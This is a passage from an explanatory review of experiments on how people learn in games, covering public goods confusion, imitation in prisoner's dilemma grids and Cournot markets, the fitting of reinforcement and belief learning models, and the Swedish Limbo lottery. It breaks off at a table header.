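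Two groups of critics replied the same year. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that measured confusion depends on the question. When Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others gave 30 coins in total, at most 4% of people misunderstood. In the second experiment, they also used an older question about whether the amount that earns the most depends on what others contribute. The correct answer is no, and 74% got it wrong.

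Nearly all of these players could find the best answer in one case, but most did not recognise that it is the same in every case. Some may also have believed that their own choice could influence the others' choices in the same round. But some may have misread an abstract question, so 74% probably overestimates the share who did not know what would earn them the most.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the experiments had no comparison group with less training and so cannot show that training removed the confusion. They also note that people still gave substantial amounts to computers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to social norms. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

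The gap between what trained people give to humans and to computers is good evidence that some of them care about others. This helps explain why people contribute, but not why contributions decline. Untrained people might give less over time mainly because they learn which choices earn them more, even if trained people give out of concern for others. Experimenters could test this by repeating the Lausanne experiment with well-trained players. If contributions still fell and payoff feedback made no difference, conditional cooperation would be the better explanation for the decline.

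### Restarts and reversals

The restart effect is the hardest finding for payoff-based learning to explain. When an experimenter unexpectedly announces that a game will start again, contributions that had fallen often recover. If players had contributed less because they learned that contributing loses money, a restart should not make them contribute more.

*Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about payoffs. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that some people may mistakenly think they are in something like a stag hunt, where contributing is profitable if enough others contribute. In their experiment, 72% of people answered that the most profitable contribution always or sometimes depends on what others give. A selfish person with this belief would match others' contributions and might try contributing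 again after a restart. This makes the learning account more plausible, but also harder to distinguish from conditional cooperation, because both now predict that people respond to what others do.

Cooperation also recovers after restarts outside the laboratory. William & Mary's *New study shows how — and why — cooperation declines over time* describes research by Nicholas Sabin and colleagues on more than 7,000 borrowers in Sierra Leone, whose groups were jointly responsible for repaying loans. Cooperation fell during each loan, returned to a high level when a new loan began, and then fell faster than before. Sabin and colleagues attribute this to fading motivation rather than learning. But a group that failed to repay lost access to future credit, so withholding a payment was not clearly the most profitable choice. This makes the borrowers' behaviour weak evidence about people who learn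 that contributing is never profitable.

Individual players also reverse their behaviour without a restart. Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people and classified 21% of the people as "Switchers", who often alternate between cooperative and selfish phases. They assumed in their statistical model that people switch between distinct intentions. But someone who was only trying out high and low contributions, as players did in the black box, could produce much the same pattern.

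## Experiments on whether people copy others

The usual derivation of the replicator dynamic assumes that people see what others earn and copy those who earn more. To test this, experimenters show people what others chose and earned, and record whether they switch to the choices that paid best.

### How payoffs affect switching

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 students into groups of 16 and placed each group on a virtual four-by-four grid. The edges of the grid joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with all four. Two cooperators got 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector who met a cooperator got 40 cents, and the cooperator got nothing. Players then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. In 15 groups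 the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

Traulsen and colleagues compared each player's payoff with that of the most successful neighbour who had made the other choice. If that neighbour earned d euros more, the player switched with a probability of about:

- 1/(1 + e^(−1.2d))

This is logit choice with a precision of 1.2 per euro, applied to a comparison with another person. A player switches 65% of the time if the neighbour earned 50 cents more and 35% of the time if the neighbour earned 50 cents less, so payoffs guided switching, but not strongly. Switching also depended on the player's current choice. Separate curves for cooperators and defectors imply that when payoffs are equal, cooperators switch 53% of the time and defectors 31%.

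Sometimes all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, so copying a neighbour could not lead to a switch. Defectors in this position still switched to cooperation in 25% of 1,400 cases, and cooperators switched to defection in 28% of 45 cases. These rates of spontaneous change are much higher than most theoretical models assume.

Some of these changes may not have been random. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 1.20 euros and could earn 1.60 by defecting. A defector surrounded by defectors loses 40 cents by cooperating, but may hope that others will follow. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) suggests that experimenting was also profitable in this setting. In simulations of the game, random changes raised average earnings over the 25 rounds, so people might experiment less in settings where doing so does not raise earnings.

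Frequent changes also weakened the effect of having fixed neighbours. In many models, cooperators survive by forming clusters in which they mostly meet one another, but no stable clusters formed in the experiment. Cooperation started at about 70% and then fell in much the same way whether or not neighbours were fixed.

### When defection looks like imitation

In the early rounds, 62% of decisions matched the rule of copying the best-paid choice in the neighbourhood, including one's own. The share that did not match, initially 38%, fell by about 4% per round and reached about 16% by the end. A player who tosses a coin between two options will match the rule half the time, so players who chose at random 76% of the time and copied 24% of the time would produce a 38% mismatch. The final mismatch corresponds to random choice 31% of the time.

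Even this decline does not prove that people increasingly copied success. A defector with k cooperating neighbours earns 40 + 30k cents and a cooperator earns 30k, so a cooperator earns more than a defector only if it has at least two more cooperating neighbours. The highest earner that a player can see is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects, for whatever reason, seems to be copying the highest earner. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks* gives this warning about its own finding that around 75% of choices matched the rule.

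*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a match of over 70% in a similar experiment. However, in its simulations of players who always copied their best-paid neighbour, cooperation either died out or spread to nearly everyone, depending on the starting conditions. It never settled at the level real people showed.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) argue in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that a better test is to compare people who can see others' payoffs with people who cannot. If people copy success, hiding the payoffs should change how they switch strategies. Economists have used this approach mostly in simulated markets, where copying and best responses lead to very different outcomes.

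### Why copying a competitor leads to overproduction

In a Cournot market, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose that three firms have no costs and that the price is 120 minus their total output:

| outputs | price | first firm's profit | profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30, 30, 30** | 30 | 900 | 900 |
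| **36, 30, 30** | 24 | 864 | 720 |
| **36, 36, 36** | 12 | 432 | 432 |
| **40, 36, 36** | 8 | 320 | 288 |
| **40, 40, 40** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **36, 40, 40** | 4 | 144 | 160 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 30, because a firm whose rivals produce 60 in total earns q(60 − q) from an output of q, which is highest at q = 30. If one firm raises its output to 36, its profit falls from 900 to 864, but each rival's profit falls to 720. That firm is now the most profitable, and if the others copy it, every firm's profit falls to 432.

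The same thing can happen again until all three produce 40 and the price equals the cost of production, which here is zero. This is the competitive outcome. A firm that then cuts its output to 36 earns 144, but its rivals earn 160, so nobody copies it. A firm that chose its best response would cut its output to 20 and earn 400. In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that firms that copy the most profitable competitor, apart from rare mistakes, spend nearly all their time at the competitive outcome.

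The argument fails if people copy someone in the same position in a different market. If every firm in many such markets produces 30 and one firm raises its output to 36, its profit falls from 900 to 864. Its counterparts in the other markets see this and still earn 900, so they don't copy it. Whom people copy can therefore determine whether they end up at the Nash equilibrium.

### Changing what firms can see

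Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, the working paper behind an article of 1999, had 120 people play in fixed markets of four firms for 40 rounds. Total output was 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. The markets differed only in what players knew:

| information | average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| **demand and costs, and rivals' total output** | 82.6 |
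| **demand and costs, and each rival's output and profit** | 91.6 |
| **own profit only** | 93.6 |
| **each rival's output and profit, with a rough description of the market** | 96.4 |
| **each rival's output and profit, with no description** | 138.9 |

Among players who knew demand and costs, seeing each rival's profit raised output from 82.6 to 91.6, as the theory of imitation predicts. Among players without this information, output reached 96.4 when they saw rivals' profits. This is closer to the competitive outcome but is weaker evidence of imitation, because output reached 93.6 even when players saw only their own profit and so had nobody to copy. Players with no description of the market made losses in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect that some did not understand the situation.

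People seem to copy success mainly when they lack the information to do better. Players who had all the information moved, on average, 37% of the way towards their best response, 34% towards their rivals' average output and only 11% towards the output of the most profitable firm. Players who had only a rough description of the market, and so could not work out a best response, moved 44% of the way towards the most profitable firm's output.

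Copying need not increase competition. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) considered a rule of following the firm that sets a good example for the group. In the three-firm market above, that would be a firm producing 20, because each firm would earn 1,200 if all three did the same. They gave players in three-firm markets one of three kinds of information. One was meant to encourage following the example, which was predicted to lead towards collusion. Another was meant to encourage copying the most profitable firm, which was predicted to lead towards the competitive outcome, and the third was meant to encourage responding to beliefs about rivals, which was predicted to lead towards the Nash outcome. The markets largely moved as predicted.

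### Competitors or people in the same position

*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2005; published as an article in 2007) gives the clearest test of whom people copy. The experiment used the three-firm market from the example, with outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40 labelled a to e. The 162 players did not know how payoffs depended on these letters. Each player kept one of three roles for all 60 rounds, and a computer regrouped the players every round, with one player in each role per group. After each round, some players saw the choices and profits of their competitors, some saw those of people with the same role in other groups, and some saw both.

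| players saw | average profit, last 30 rounds | simulated imitators |
|---|---|---|
| **people in the same role** | 805 | 855 |
| **both** | 691 | 591 |
| **their competitors** | 605 | 205 |

The simulated players had an 80% chance of copying the best-paid choice they saw and otherwise chose at random. Real players' profits came in the order the simulation predicted, although they had not differed significantly in the first round. But the gap between the highest and lowest profits was 200 points, compared with 650 in the simulation, so copying was only part of what people did. The average profit of 805 among people who watched others in the same role doesn't show that they learned the Nash equilibrium, which pays 900, because players who always chose at random would average 855.

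Individual choices were also only partly consistent with imitation. Players either took the best-paid choice they had seen or kept their own in 58% of decisions, compared with 35% for simulated random players. About one player in ten did so more than 80% of the time. However, in 27% to 42% of decisions, depending on the information provided, players switched to something they had not just seen anyone choose, which a pure imitator would never do.

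As Schlag's theory predicts, people who switched were more likely to pick the best-paid choice the further its payoff exceeded their own. A gap of 100 points raised that probability by 5.5 percentage points when they saw competitors and by 2.5 when they saw people in the same role. Players trying to earn more should have responded more strongly to people in the same role, since a competitor's success came partly at their own expense and they had not been told that all roles had the same payoffs. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that evolution may have primed people to keep up with direct rivals, but their experiment did not test this.

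Differences between firms weaken the theoretical argument for the competitive outcome, but they seem to have less effect on how people behave. Suppose all three firms in the example produce 40, and one has fixed costs 20 points lower than the others. If that firm cuts its output to 36, it still earns more than its rivals, who may then copy it. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed that with such differences, imitators should spend some time at every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. In their experiments, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

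### Copying that fades with experience

Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, shortened each round to four seconds so that 72 people could play 1,200. Players saw everyone's output and profit but did not know how the market worked, and they changed partners only after every 400 rounds. The numbers below are outputs per firm:

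| | collusive | Nash | competitive | observed, first 50 rounds | observed, last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **two firms** | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.28 |
| **three firms** | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.08 |

Output started well above the Nash level, as in the shorter experiments, and then fell below it without settling there. In the first 50 rounds, players moved about 60% of the way towards the highest output in their market, which was also the most profitable. By the last 50 rounds this tendency was no longer detectable, and players instead moved towards the others' average output, by 32% of the distance in two-firm markets and 56% in three-firm markets. They also tended to continue changes that had raised their profit and reverse those that had lowered it.

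People therefore kept copying, but they copied what others did instead of what had paid best. This supports collusion, because when a firm cuts its output, its rivals follow and everyone earns more, while a firm that raises its output gains only until the others match it. Players colluded without learning their best responses. This probably depended on meeting the same people for hundreds of rounds, since a firm with new rivals every round would rarely benefit from others copying its cuts.

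### Reinforcement instead of imitation

In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that models of cooperation often disagree with experiments because the models assume that people imitate each other. Outside the laboratory, people usually see what others do but not what others earn, so Zheng and colleagues favour models in which people learn from their own results.

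Many of these models use Q-learning, a method from computer science. A player keeps a score for each action in each situation, such as "we both cooperated last time". After every round, the player replaces a fraction α of the latest action's score with the payoff from that round plus γ times the best score in the new situation. The factor γ is how much the player values future payoffs. The player usually chooses the action with the highest score and occasionally chooses one at random.

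In one prisoner's dilemma that the review describes, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. Simulated pairs that forget slowly and value the future highly mostly cooperate. They learn to repeat a choice that went well and change one that went badly. Someone who defects against such a partner gets 1.2, but both then defect and get 0 in the next round before they return to cooperation. Cooperating brings 1 in both rounds, which is better for anyone who values the next payoff at more than a fifth of the current one.

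This explains how learners could cooperate without copying anyone, but it does not show that people learn this way. The simulated players made a random choice only 1% of the time, so most would have made none in the 25 rounds of the grid experiment. Replacing imitation with reinforcement does not by itself explain how often people in that experiment changed their choices.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares the two approaches more directly. Its simulated players cooperated with a probability that depended on their own last choice and on how many neighbours had cooperated, and they adjusted this tendency by various rules. Reinforcement was the only rule that reproduced all the experimental results considered, even when the players' tendencies also changed at random. However, the comparison concerns group results, and different individual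 rules can produce the same group results.

People may well learn by both imitation and reinforcement. In the experiment with competitors and roles, players were less likely to abandon a choice that had earned a large part of their past income, but the payoffs they saw others get still affected them. Zheng and colleagues also describe models that mix imitation with reinforcement, in which cooperation is often highest at some intermediate mix.

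### Using the replicator dynamic to describe people

The replicator dynamic can hold even if people don't imitate each other, because Cross's reinforcement rule leads to the same equation. The equation also predicts the correct direction of change whenever people are more likely to switch to choices that pay more, as they were in the grid and market experiments.

The main thing the replicator dynamic leaves out is spontaneous change in strategy. Under this equation, defection would take over completely in a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma from the grid experiment. But in the groups with fixed neighbours, cooperation averaged 27% over the first 24 rounds, and it could hardly disappear while a quarter of isolated defectors tried cooperating again each round. Describing people's behaviour therefore requires adding a term for spontaneous changes or using an equation that already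 allows for them, such as the logit dynamic.

The equation also assumes that people compare themselves with others who face the same situation, in a population too large for one person to affect everyone's payoff. Traders or commuters in a large city may roughly meet these conditions, but a few firms that watch one another do not, and copying can lead such firms away from the Nash equilibrium even if they follow the copying rule perfectly. The replicator dynamic is most plausible early on, when people can see who is doing well but understand little else, as with lottery players who copy winning numbers. With more experience, people may change the rule they use, which the equation treats as fixed.

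## Fitting learning rules to recorded choices

The order of a person's choices contains more information about their learning rule than group averages do. A learning rule assigns a probability to each possible next choice based on what the player has seen so far, and researchers can compare those probabilities with the choices the player made.

### Three rounds under two rules

Take hawk-dove with the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, and suppose a player has met three doves in a row:

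| round | own choice | opponent | payoff | payoff from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | dove | dove | 9 | 15 |
| **2** | hawk | dove | 15 | 9 |
| **3** | dove | dove | 9 | 15 |

Under the simplest Erev–Roth reinforcement rule, the probability of each choice is proportional to the total it has earned. Dove has earned 18 and hawk 15, so the probability of hawk in round 4 is 15/33, or 45%. Hawk earned more per try, but dove has the higher total because the player tried it twice.

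A belief learner looks at what opponents did. All three played dove, so the player expects 15 from hawk and 9 from dove. Under fictitious play, the player is certain to choose hawk. Under logit choice with a precision of 0.2 per point, the probability of hawk is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2 × 6)), or 77%.

A rule's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gave to all the choices people made. If the player chooses hawk, the likelihood of belief learning rises relative to that of reinforcement by a factor of 0.77/0.45, or 1.7. To estimate a parameter such as precision, researchers find the value that maximizes the likelihood. Strict fictitious play is unsuitable for this method because a single choice it ruled out would make its likelihood zero. This is one reason nearly every fitted rule includes some noise.

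A rule with extra parameters always fits at least as well as its own special cases, partly by fitting noise. Researchers therefore estimate the parameters on some of the data and score the predictions on the rest. They also choose how much of the recorded history to use. One-step prediction uses the player's real history before every choice. In a simulation, artificial players start from round 1 and respond only to one another, so errors can build up over the session.

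### Reinforcement against belief learning

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev tested their reinforcement rule with simulations in a 1995 article. In one game, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In the standard equilibrium, responders accept almost anything. Like real people, the simulated players stayed far from this outcome but moved quickly to equilibrium in two other games. Responders lose almost nothing by rejecting a tiny offer, so they learn slowly to accept it, while proposers lose a lot from each rejection and soon learn to offer more.

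In 1998 Erev and Roth analyzed long experiments on games whose only equilibrium is mixed. They simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter reinforcement rule predicted play better than the equilibrium. Their predictions improved when they added forgetting and experimentation, or when they used a noisy form of fictitious play instead.

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined reinforcement and belief learning in the EWA model and estimated the mixture from three data sets. The weight on forgone payoffs, δ, was about 0.5, halfway between pure reinforcement and pure belief learning. Memory loss was between 0 and 0.2, and the parameter that separates running totals from averages varied across its whole range. Camerer and Ho generally rejected both special cases, although belief models did better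 in some constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always have the same sum.

The working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), shows why held-out data matter. Reinforcement learning often fit the estimation data better than belief learning did but predicted the held-out data less accurately.

Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, later addressed the complaint that EWA has too many parameters with a "self-tuning" version that estimates only precision. In this version, players forget faster when opponents' recent choices differ from their earlier ones, and they pay attention to a forgone payoff only if it was at least as high as the one they got. Across seven games, it predicted behaviour in new games as well as the full model did.

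### Twelve games, scored in two ways

*Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) reports the most informative comparison because it scores the same rules by both methods. In the experiment, 864 students each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Each game had only one equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Players kept the same role throughout, and a computer paired them at random within groups of eight.

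Besides reinforcement and self-tuning EWA, the contest included two new rules:

- **Action sampling.** The player draws a few of the opponents' past choices at random and picks the best reply to them.
- **Impulse matching.** After each round, the player adds the difference between the two payoffs to the total for whichever choice would have paid more, and then chooses in proportion to these totals. Payoffs below what the player could have guaranteed count double, as losses.

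For one-step prediction, Chmura and colleagues gave a rule 1 − 2(1 − p)² points whenever a player made a choice to which it had assigned probability p. A certain and correct prediction scores 1, a coin toss 0.5, and a certain but wrong prediction −1. For the simulations, they measured the squared distance between simulated and real choice frequencies, so lower is better. The last column gives the frequencies of two of the choices, left and up, in one of the games:

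| rule | rank in one-step prediction | distance in simulation | left and up in game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **self-tuning EWA** | 1 | 0.081 | 54%, 49% |
| **impulse matching** | 2 | about 0.0045 | 77%, 16% |
| **reinforcement** | 3 | about 0.08 | 50%, 13% |
| **action sampling** | 4 | 0.0047 | 76%, 21% |
| **real players** | | | 79%, 16% |

The self-tuning rule best predicted the next choice, but in simulation it was about 18 times as far from real behaviour as impulse matching. Simulated self-tuning players chose almost evenly in all twelve games, whereas people did not. The rule works well with real histories, but when simulated players supply one another's histories, their errors compound. Its best precision also differed by task, at 0.44 for one-step prediction and 0.28 for simulation.

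None of the rules predicted individuals very well. The best, self-tuning EWA, scored 0.637, against 0.5 for a coin toss. Although people repeated their last choice 74% of the time, the rule "always repeat" scored below 0.5 because its errors were penalized heavily. Predicting a repeat with probability 0.74 would have scored about 0.615, so a rule that ignores payoffs can achieve most of self-tuning EWA's lead over a coin toss.

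Chmura and colleagues also tested the rules against a tougher benchmark, which always predicts the average choice frequencies in the game. A rule that correctly describes how people adjust should beat it. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching did, and they are also the two rules in which players compare what they got with what they could have got.

### When forgone payoffs matter

Pure reinforcement is a natural fit for the black-box experiments, because players could not know what another choice would have paid. When people can find this out, the information matters most if their own payoffs are an unreliable sign of which choice is better.

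*Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information* (Masiliūnas, 2023) tested this with a game in which two players invest money to win a prize. A player's chance of winning equals their share of the total investment. People usually invest far too much, which economists have attributed to a love of winning, spite or a taste for risk. Masiliūnas suspected instead that players learn slowly because a bad investment can win by luck and opponents keep changing how much they invest.

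Masiliūnas removed the luck in some sessions by dividing the prize in proportion to investment. In some he also showed players what every other investment would have earned in the last round. Average investment matched the Nash equilibrium only when he did both. Players always saw their opponent's choice, so they could have worked out the forgone payoffs, but apparently few did. A preference for winning cannot easily explain why displaying these payoffs helped. Masiliūnas also fitted a model that combined reinforcement, beliefs and various preferences, and it fitted well mainly because of reinforcement.

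### Different rules, nearly the same data

In 2001 the economist Timothy Salmon questioned whether comparing how well learning rules fit recorded choices can identify the right rule. He generated artificial choices from known rules and found that the usual statistical methods often failed to identify which rule had produced them. In 2002 Ed Hopkins showed that, on average, choices change in closely related ways under Erev–Roth reinforcement and noisy fictitious play. Both resemble the replicator dynamic with some noise added, and they differ mainly in speed.

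The problem is worst near a mixed equilibrium, where all choices have about the same expected payoff and every sensible rule predicts roughly the same probabilities. Suppose the correct rule gives hawk a probability of 52% and another rule gives it 48%. On average, it takes about 940 choices for the correct rule to become 20 times as likely as the other. With probabilities of 77% and 45%, as in the earlier example, it takes about 15.

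Games in which the predictions differ greatly are therefore far more useful for distinguishing between learning rules than extra rounds of a game in which they don't. Researchers can also test their methods on artificial data before applying them to real data. Ichimura and Bracht (2001) did this for a game with a single mixed equilibrium, comparing estimates based on round-to-round changes with estimates based on the entire path of play. This kind of check shows whether a method can recover the parameters of a rule that is among the candidates, but it doesn't help if people follow a rule that researchers haven't included.

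### Pooling people who differ

Most early studies estimated a single set of parameters for everyone. Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006 that if people differ, using a single set can strongly bias the results in favour of reinforcement learning over belief learning.

Suppose nobody learns. In every round, half the players choose hawk with 80% probability and the other half with 20% probability. In the pooled data, players who have just chosen hawk choose it again 68% of the time, while those who have just chosen dove switch to hawk 32% of the time. This difference arises only because the earlier choice indicates which kind of player made it, but it can look as if choosing hawk makes people more likely to choose it again. A reinforcement rule can fit this pattern because it uses the player's own past choices. A belief rule uses the opponents' choices, which carry no information about the player's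 type.

The continuous-time hawk-dove experiment showed that differences of this size are realistic. The bias may also have helped self-tuning EWA in the comparison across twelve games, because that rule gives extra weight to the player's own choice and Chmura and colleagues estimated a single precision for all players.

Wilcox found that letting parameters vary between people greatly reduces the bias, even if the researcher gets the form of the variation wrong. But fitting separate parameters to each person can exaggerate how much people differed to begin with, because people who start out identical can have different experiences and end up behaving differently.

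### Predicting cooperation before an experiment

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, avoid some of these problems by setting a more modest goal. They try to predict how much a group will cooperate without using any data on how that group played. Their data cover 161 sessions of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with 2,612 people and 232,298 choices. In each match, two people play until a random draw ends it, and then everyone gets a new partner.

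Mutual cooperation pays 1 each per round and mutual defection 0. The rule has six parameters, and the numbers below are the average estimates:

1. In the first round of a match, a player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(−0.268 + 1.291M + E))). E stands for experience and starts at 0.
2. M measures how safe cooperation is. It is the chance of another round minus the chance at which "cooperate until someone defects" and "always defect" would pay the same against a partner equally likely to use either.
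3. After the match, E rises by 0.182 times the player's total payoff if they opened with cooperation, and falls by the same amount if they opened with defection.
4. In later rounds, players cooperate 99.5% of the time if both cooperated in the last round, 35.5% if only one did, and 1.2% if neither did.

Suppose M is 0, so that 43% of people open with cooperation. Someone who cooperates with their partner for five rounds earns 5, which raises their chance of opening the next match with cooperation to about 66%. Someone who defects against a cooperator earns 3, then nothing in four rounds of mutual defection, which lowers that chance to 31%. Each opening move became more likely after it earned something, and the increase was larger for cooperation because it earned more.

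Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated whole sessions with this rule and compared the results with sessions they had left out of the estimation. The table gives the typical error in the predicted rate of cooperation (the square root of the mean squared error), in percentage points:

| what they predicted | same rate everywhere | regression on M | best machine-learning method | learning rule |
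|---|---|---|---|---|
| **other sessions** | 22.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| **unfamiliar ranges of M** | 29.7 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| **second halves, from first halves** | 26.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 14.8 |

For sessions like those used in estimation, the rule's lead over machine learning is not statistically significant. The lead is larger for unfamiliar conditions, where it falls just short of significance against the best machine-learning method, and it is significant for later play. A theory should help in these two cases because they lie outside the range of the data that a flexible method learns from. The data set is also small by machine-learning standards, with only one average per session.

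A rival model, in which players form beliefs about how many others use tit-for-tat or always defect, had an error of 13.8 points for other sessions. Reinforcement may do well here because it is hard for players to know what another choice would have earned. A player who opened with defection can see that the partner cooperated, but not how the rest of the match would have gone if both had cooperated at the start.

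Allowing for two types of player hardly improved these predictions. This does not answer Wilcox's objection, because the predictions were only of group averages. Allowing for types helped somewhat when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted individual choices instead.

The simulations also give a reason to distrust small experiments. With M = 0.11 and 14 players, the predicted cooperation rate after 10,000 matches has a median of 40%, but the middle 90% of simulated groups range from 0% to 79%, even though all the players follow the same rule and differ only in luck. An experimenter who found 10% cooperation in one session and 70% in another might look for a difference between the participants when chance alone could explain the gap.

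### Simulated players as stand-ins for people

Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard proposed individual evolutionary learning (IEL) partly to predict the results of experiments that have not been run, which might make some of them unnecessary. Each simulated player starts with a random collection of possible strategies. After every round, the player works out what each strategy would have earned, replaces poor ones with copies of good ones and occasionally tries something new. The method suits games with hundreds of possible choices, where learning only from strategies actually tried would take far too long.

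Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2024), in *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games*, tested IEL with parameter values from earlier studies instead of fitting new ones. In a beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a target, such as half the average, wins. With that target, everyone picks 0 in equilibrium, and real groups approach this over several rounds. They approach it much more slowly when the target is half the highest number picked. In one such session, the median guess was still 20 after ten rounds.

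IEL reproduced the main differences between nine versions of the game. When Anufriev and colleagues started the simulations from people's first guesses, IEL fitted better than the other simple learning rules in most versions where players picked one number and all versions where they picked two. It still captured the differences between versions without those guesses, as it would have to if it were used in place of an experiment.

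Individual evolutionary learning (IEL) did less well in *Learning to Alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018). In the paper's game, two players both want to coordinate, but one outcome pays the first player 15 and the second 9, while the other reverses these payoffs. Many pairs of people learn to take turns. Simulated players using ordinary reinforcement learning or experience-weighted attraction (EWA) never do, and settle on one of the two outcomes. Simulated IEL players can consider plans several rounds long and sometimes alternate, but less often than people who know both sides' payoffs.

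When Arifovic and Ledyard made the payoffs unequal and hid the other player's payoffs from people, people and simulated players settled and alternated in almost identical proportions. To match people who had full information, Arifovic and Ledyard had to start some simulated players with the idea of taking turns, choosing the share of such players to fit the data. People who know that the other person is getting 9 seem to think of taking turns, a solution that trial and error finds only occasionally. IEL is therefore a risky replacement for an experiment in which people might recognise a fair arrangement.

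### Models that computers find

Researchers have also let computers search for the model, and neural networks are the best predictors of what people choose when they play a game once. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a network that provably cannot form beliefs about other players and respond to them. It predicted far worse than GameNet, the leading unrestricted network, but did equally well once the researchers added modelled players who respond to its predictions. People therefore do some strategic thinking before any learning, and a learning rule that starts everyone at random will miss it. However, these networks describe only a single choice, so they don't show how choices change with experience.

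Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used automatic search to find short programs that predict a player's next move. Their data cover 411 people who played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents, usually for 300 rounds. The search system, AlphaEvolve, has a language model write the programs. It fits each program to the data, scores it for accuracy and simplicity, and has the language model try to improve on the better ones.

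On games held out from the search, the best program predicted people's moves significantly better than an extended version of EWA and about as well as a neural network. Some of the gain over EWA may come from the extended version being too large. It keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds, and in a game of 300 rounds each history comes up fewer than four times on average.

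Unlike the neural network, the program can be read. In the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best, a player learns how well each move has done after each combination of the last two moves, using only the payoffs they received. The player also counts how often the opponent has used each move, favours the best reply to those frequencies and has some tendency to repeat their own last move. This combines reinforcement and belief learning, much as Camerer and Ho found, although the search had started from a program that chose at random.

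Such a simple tally does not capture an opponent's tendency to play paper after rock, which is consistent with people doing no better than chance against the more complicated opponents. Wang and colleagues had several language models play the same opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, and the programs that described their play kept track of such sequences, so these models would be poor stand-ins for human players in this game.

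The computer opponents never learned the way people do, so the program may not describe how two people learn about each other. Wang and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to everybody, because most people played only one game. The program's tendency to repeat moves may therefore be partly the effect Wilcox described, in which lasting differences between people look like a habit they all share.

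## Learning observed in markets, lotteries and board games

Field tests of mixed strategies in tennis and football use highly experienced players. Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2014) point out in *Learning by Imitation in Games* that such tests do not show how the players learned to mix. Learning is easier to observe when many people start a new game at once and the rules then stay the same.

### The lowest number that nobody else picks

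In January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company introduced Limbo, a daily lottery in which players pick whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. The winner is the player who picks the lowest number that no one else has picked. If six people pick 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5, the person who picked 2 wins. Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2018), in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games*, analysed the first 49 draws, which averaged 53,783 bets each. A bet cost about 1 euro, and the winner got at least 10,000 euros.

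The game has a single symmetric equilibrium, which is mixed. Let mₖ be the average number of people who pick k, and suppose that the total number of players varies at random (following a Poisson distribution):

1. Someone who picks k is alone on that number with probability e^(−mₖ).
2. They still lose if exactly one person picks some lower number i, which happens with probability mᵢe^(−mᵢ). Their chance of winning is therefore e^(−mₖ) times the product of 1 − mᵢe^(−mᵢ) over all lower numbers.
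3. In equilibrium, k and k + 1 must be equally good. Setting their chances equal gives e^(mₖ₊₁) = e^(mₖ) − mₖ.
4. So mₖ equals e^(mₖ) − e^(mₖ₊₁). When we add this up over all numbers, nearly everything cancels and leaves e^(m₁) − 1, which must equal the average number of bets.

With 53,783 bets, m₁ is the natural logarithm of 53,784, or 10.9. In equilibrium, about 11 people pick 1, about 8 pick 5,000, and almost nobody picks a number above 5,500. Few players can have worked this out, yet their choices moved towards it:

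| | week 1 | week 2 | week 4 | week 7 | equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
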